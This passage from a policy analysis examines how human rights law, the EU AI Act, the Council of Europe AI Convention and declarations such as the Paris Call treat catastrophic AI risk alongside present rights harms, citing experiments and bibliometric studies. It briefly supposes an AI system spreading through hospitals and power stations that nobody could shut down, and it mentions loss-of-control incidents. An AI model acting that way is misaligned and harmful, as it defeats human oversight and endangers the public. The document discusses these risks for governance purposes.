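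If an AI system were spreading through hospitals and power stations and nobody could shut it down, that could well qualify as an emergency. A frontier model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster almost certainly would not, because a small background risk is not a crisis. The Court has never required an emergency to be short, but a measure becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. Permanent rules on AI therefore must pass the ordinary proportionality test. Most European governments relied on the ordinary limits on rights even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when only about ten of them derogated.

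Some rights survive any emergency:

- the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war;
- the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment;
- the ban on slavery;
- the ban on punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it.

Two of these could matter in an AI emergency. If someone stole a dangerous model and hid copies of it, the police could not torture the thief to find them, however many lives were at stake. In 2010 the European Court ruled against Germany because police officers had threatened a suspect with severe pain to find a kidnapped child they believed to be alive. If a researcher published a model's weights a month before parliament made this a crime, no court could convict the researcher under the new law, even if the model later helped to kill thousands. The UN covenant's list is longer and includes freedom of thought, conscience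 and religion.

### What the law leaves open

A government's duty to act under human rights law is clearest when a credible test has found a specific, deadly capability in an AI model, the government has power over that model, and an affordable precaution is available. The law constrains the government most when officials want to monitor everyone to find a few attackers, or to rely on emergency powers for a permanent danger.

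Human rights law gives very little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. No human rights court has set a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe like those nuclear regulators use, and the Court's usual test of reasonable measures does not produce one. A government might well meet its obligations whether it banned a model with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster or allowed it after requiring careful testing.

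The right to life can also support either side of that decision. Delaying a model's release by a year might prevent a pandemic, or it might postpone a treatment that would have saved thousands of patients. The pandemic's potential victims and the patients have the same right, and neither group can show in advance which of its members would die. The judges in the Swiss case left choices between competing policies mainly to elected governments, and would probably do the same here.

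## Whether legal mandates or competition for attention explain the split

Human rights law leaves governments so much choice about catastrophic risk that it cannot explain why officials built separate schemes for catastrophic risks and harms to people's rights. One possible explanation is that each body does what its legal mandate allows. This works fairly well for treaties but poorly for bodies that ministers can redirect with a letter. Another possible explanation is that talk of catastrophe takes attention, money and staff away from present harms to people's rights. Studies of public opinion give this little support, and nobody seems to have tested it properly on government budgets.

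### What each body may do in law

| Body | Legal basis | Who can change it | Could it address both kinds of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Its Statute, a 1949 treaty | Member states, by amending the treaty | Yes, through the right to life, but not in national defence |
| European Union | EU treaties, mainly the power to regulate the internal market | All member states, by amending the treaties | Yes, for AI on the EU market, but not in national security |
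| UN human rights office | A 1993 General Assembly resolution | The General Assembly | Yes, but only by advising and reporting |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government decision of 2023 | Ministers | Yes |
| US testing centre, CAISI | A Commerce Department decision | The commerce secretary, within limits set by Congress | Yes |
| US state legislatures | State constitutions | Voters and legislators | Yes, unless federal law overrides them |

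The Council of Europe had the least freedom to choose its framing. According to Chatham House, when its Committee of Ministers ordered the AI treaty in 2022, it required negotiators to build on the organisation's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators could have said more about threats to life, but a treaty mainly about testing frontier models would have been hard to fit into those instructions.

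The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights does not create one. Legislators therefore based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them replace differing national rules that obstruct trade. They added Article 16, on personal data, for some limits on police use of biometrics and profiling. The reliance on Article 114 helps explain why the Act treats an asylum tool as a product, but not why legislators would favour either framing, because differing national rules on frontier models would obstruct trade just as much as differing rules on hiring software.

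Volker Türk's mandate as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights is to promote and protect all human rights, including the right to life, so he needed no new mandate to move from warning about privacy to warning about human extinction. His legal position was the same in 2023 and 2026, so his emphasis probably shifted because of changes in the technology and the public debate about it.

If mandates explain the split, bodies with broad powers should use both framings. The EU does, and so does California, which has a law on catastrophic risk and civil rights rules on automated hiring. But the UK institute stopped working on bias in 2025 without any change in the law. Counting the minister's letter to Parliament as a new mandate would make the explanation almost circular, since it would amount to saying that the institute stopped because a minister told it to.

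The EU's Code of Practice is a cleaner test of the mandate explanation, because its drafters made assessing discrimination risks optional while the AI Act stayed the same. Their stated reason was that other laws would handle these risks better. This is a judgement about policy, so it doesn't support the possible defence that they had only come to understand the Act better. In both cases the law allowed either result, and people chose one for political or practical reasons.

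### How national security came to be excluded

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military AI but did not expressly exclude national security. Member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to them. Legislators then widened the exclusion, and under Article 2(3) the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor.

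That dispute also decided the outcome in the Council of Europe. The Commission negotiated the Convention for the EU and slowed the talks until member states gave it a formal mandate in November 2022. The mandate did not allow the Commission to include national security.

The United States, then under President Biden, wanted the treaty to cover national security. Its negotiators argued that any government might later ask to join, and that a country that used AI for repression, such as China, would then have to accept limits on its security services or stay out. The Americans gave way when the EU and others kept opposing this. Hoxtell's account relies heavily on interviews that outsiders cannot check, but it usefully challenges the assumption that Washington always wants to exempt national security from human rights law.

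Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law. Civil society groups helped to secure that condition. It adds few obligations because human rights treaties already bind security services, but it makes the exclusion harder to present as permission to ignore those treaties. The groups were still unhappy, and Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, quotes their warning that a text with broad exemptions for both security and companies would offer "little meaningful protection".

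The Council of Europe's mandate did not require all of this. Its Statute excludes national defence, which is narrower than national security, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly judges surveillance by intelligence agencies. The EU's member states chose to limit the Commission's mandate, and because they also belong to the Council of Europe, they could have accepted duties on security individually.

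Legal powers were a more genuine constraint on rules for private companies. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and Biden's executive orders mostly applied to federal agencies. Hoxtell reports that American negotiators therefore said they could accept binding rules only for public authorities and firms acting for them. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let states opt out, but it did not prevail.

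### What the exclusions leave to security agencies

| Situation | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a frontier model to the public | Applies | The state must address the risks |
| Police use AI to profile suspects | Applies | Applies |
| An intelligence agency builds a hacking system solely for its own use | Does not apply | The state need not apply it |
| An army uses an AI system to select targets | Does not apply | Does not apply |

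Most catastrophic risk from commercial models falls under the AI Act. If a terrorist uses a public chatbot to design a pathogen, the attack is a national security emergency, but the company that made the model still has to follow the Act's rules on systemic risk. The same is true if a company sells a general-purpose model to an army as well as to everyone else, because the military exclusion covers only the army's own system.

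The exclusions matter more for dangers that states create themselves. An intelligence agency could lose control of an autonomous hacking system, or criminals could steal it. In 2017, attackers used a conventional hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England. The EU's AI Office could not inspect an AI version of such a tool in advance. Patients could perhaps sue the state afterwards under the European Convention on Human Rights, if they could find out which state was responsible.

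A government might also argue that its tests of frontier models protect national security. If the UK ratified the Convention and made that argument, much of the AI Security Institute's work could fall outside the Convention. The officials who know most about a model's dangers would then have no duty under the Convention to consider whose rights the model threatens.

### The argument that catastrophe crowds out present harms

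A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for action on actual risks instead. Roytburg and Miller (2025) explain the reasoning behind such complaints in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Talent, funding and attention are limited, so governments that devote them to unlikely disasters have less for the harms that already fall hardest on marginalised people. Those people's claims have to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative danger.

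Critics also suspect that technology companies would rather debate future machines than their current products. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that rich countries' fear of extinction can leave people in poorer countries to bear AI's present harms.

"Present harms" does not always mean harms to rights, though. The same article reports that a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks the committee identified included cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. A government could follow this advice without addressing harms to rights such as biased hiring tools.

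### Experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

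Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate risks such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

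The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, since some results will look significant by chance when researchers test dozens.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
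| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

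One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce this. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the Americans who took part. But that experiment included no Britons, so nobody has repeated the test in Britain, where the government removed bias from its testing institute's remit.

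The design has other limits. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas ministers and officials hear about AI risk for years. Participants could also report more worry about every risk at once, but a finance ministry cannot spend the same pound on both testing for biological weapons and investigating discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

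### Money and staff

The evidence on budgets is thin and mostly indirect. Britain's equality regulator had a frozen budget long before the AI Security Institute existed. The UN human rights office lost about 300 jobs in 2025 because governments had cut their contributions, for reasons unrelated to AI. The EU delayed its high-risk rules over cost and readiness. In all three cases, rights protection would probably have been short of money or time even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

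The Alan Turing Institute fits the critics' claim more closely. It had done important work on human rights, including writing the original proposal for the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister who had taken bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit, told the Turing Institute to make defence and national security the core of its work and warned that the government might review its funding. But defence is a different subject from preventing AI catastrophes, and Kyle wanted to build up Britain's own capabilities. The case is therefore better evidence that security priorities can displace work on rights than that fear of extinction does so.

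A proper test would track the same budget lines and posts over several years. For example, researchers could count how many British officials worked on AI bias before and after the change of remit, and find out where they went. Without such figures, the crowding-out claim remains plausible but unproven for governments.

### How separate the researchers are

Governments recruit experts from research communities, so a divide between researchers could carry over into official schemes. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to sort 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% dealt only with safety and 46% only with ethics, while 9.5% mixed the two.

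They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. If the labels had been assigned at random across the same network, the figure would have been 21.5%.

The gap is real, but smaller than the 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, so nearly all of this dependence comes from how researchers generally collaborate, with a few prolific people linking everyone else. And 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile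 with two closed camps.

Co-authorship data also miss people who read and use each other's work, and the study leaves out journals and preprints. An earlier comparison of the two literatures likewise found far more mutual neglect than hostility. Neither study shows that one group takes the other's funding. Hiring is more likely to affect governments, because an agency that recruits mainly from one camp will get that camp's questions and tests.

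Roytburg and Miller believe the divide has already reached policy. They cite the first International AI Safety Report, of January 2025, which they criticise for largely neglecting bias and fairness. The criticism is too harsh for that report, which listed bias as a risk in its own right, but it fits the second edition much better.

### The International AI Safety Report narrows its list

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate expert advisers. The table compares the risks in the first edition, as listed in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), with those in the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).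 "Systemic" risks here are those that come from the widespread use of AI, which differs from the EU's definition.

| Type of risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
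| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; the global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; the environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope, after consultation, to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement the UN's scientific panel, which considers broader effects. The first reason resembles the EU drafters' interest in what is new about the most capable models, and has the same weakness.

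The second edition still covers some harms other than catastrophe, including non-consensual intimate images, job losses and people's emotional reliance on AI companions. The division of labour with the UN has partly worked. The UN panel's preliminary findings, published five months later, include discrimination and privacy, but a government that read only the safety report would miss them.

Legal mandates do not explain the narrowing. The Bletchley Declaration covered rights as well as catastrophic harm, and the same summit produced both editions. The writers had full discretion over the content, and there is no sign that the UK AI Security Institute asked for the change, although it provides part of the secretariat and had stopped working on bias a year earlier.

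### From joint lists to joint duties

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, puts both kinds of harm in one sentence, with "engineered pandemics" near the start and "systematic human rights violations" at the end. More than 300 prominent people have now signed it, including former heads of state. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* points out that the call demands no concrete next steps, though it suggests a path towards a binding treaty. In late November 2026, the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to start talks on a framework.

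National leaders did not mention human rights by name when they wrote their own text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it in September 2026. They asked for compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that would bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They also wanted AI to comply with international law, which includes human rights law.

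The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, with others still able to join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies.

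The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models that focuses on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models under their control. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Reportable incidents are mainly "serious cyber and AI control incidents", so it probably wouldn't count if an employer discovered that a model rejects female applicants.

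In the passage that comes closest to offering a remedy, policymakers accept that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They want this partly to protect the people affected and partly to give companies legal certainty. The passage offers no remedy to an individual victim of discrimination.

The Call leaves out human rights, but it is still weak as a safety agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

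The Paris Call is hard to explain by legal mandates. Heads of government have about the broadest mandates possible, and Canada, Japan, Norway and the UK have all also signed the Council of Europe's Convention. They could have covered both subjects in one document, but they signed a rights treaty, which they have been slow to ratify, and a separate declaration on dangerous models. Each text probably reflects who was invited and what the host wanted to achieve more than any legal limit on the signatories.

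Listing both kinds of harm therefore does little by itself. The red lines letter lists both but isn't binding, and the Paris Call makes more specific promises but covers only one. Duties covering both have appeared where someone had the authority to impose them. The White House imposed them on federal agencies in 2024, and EU legislators imposed them on model providers through the AI Act's rule on serious incidents.
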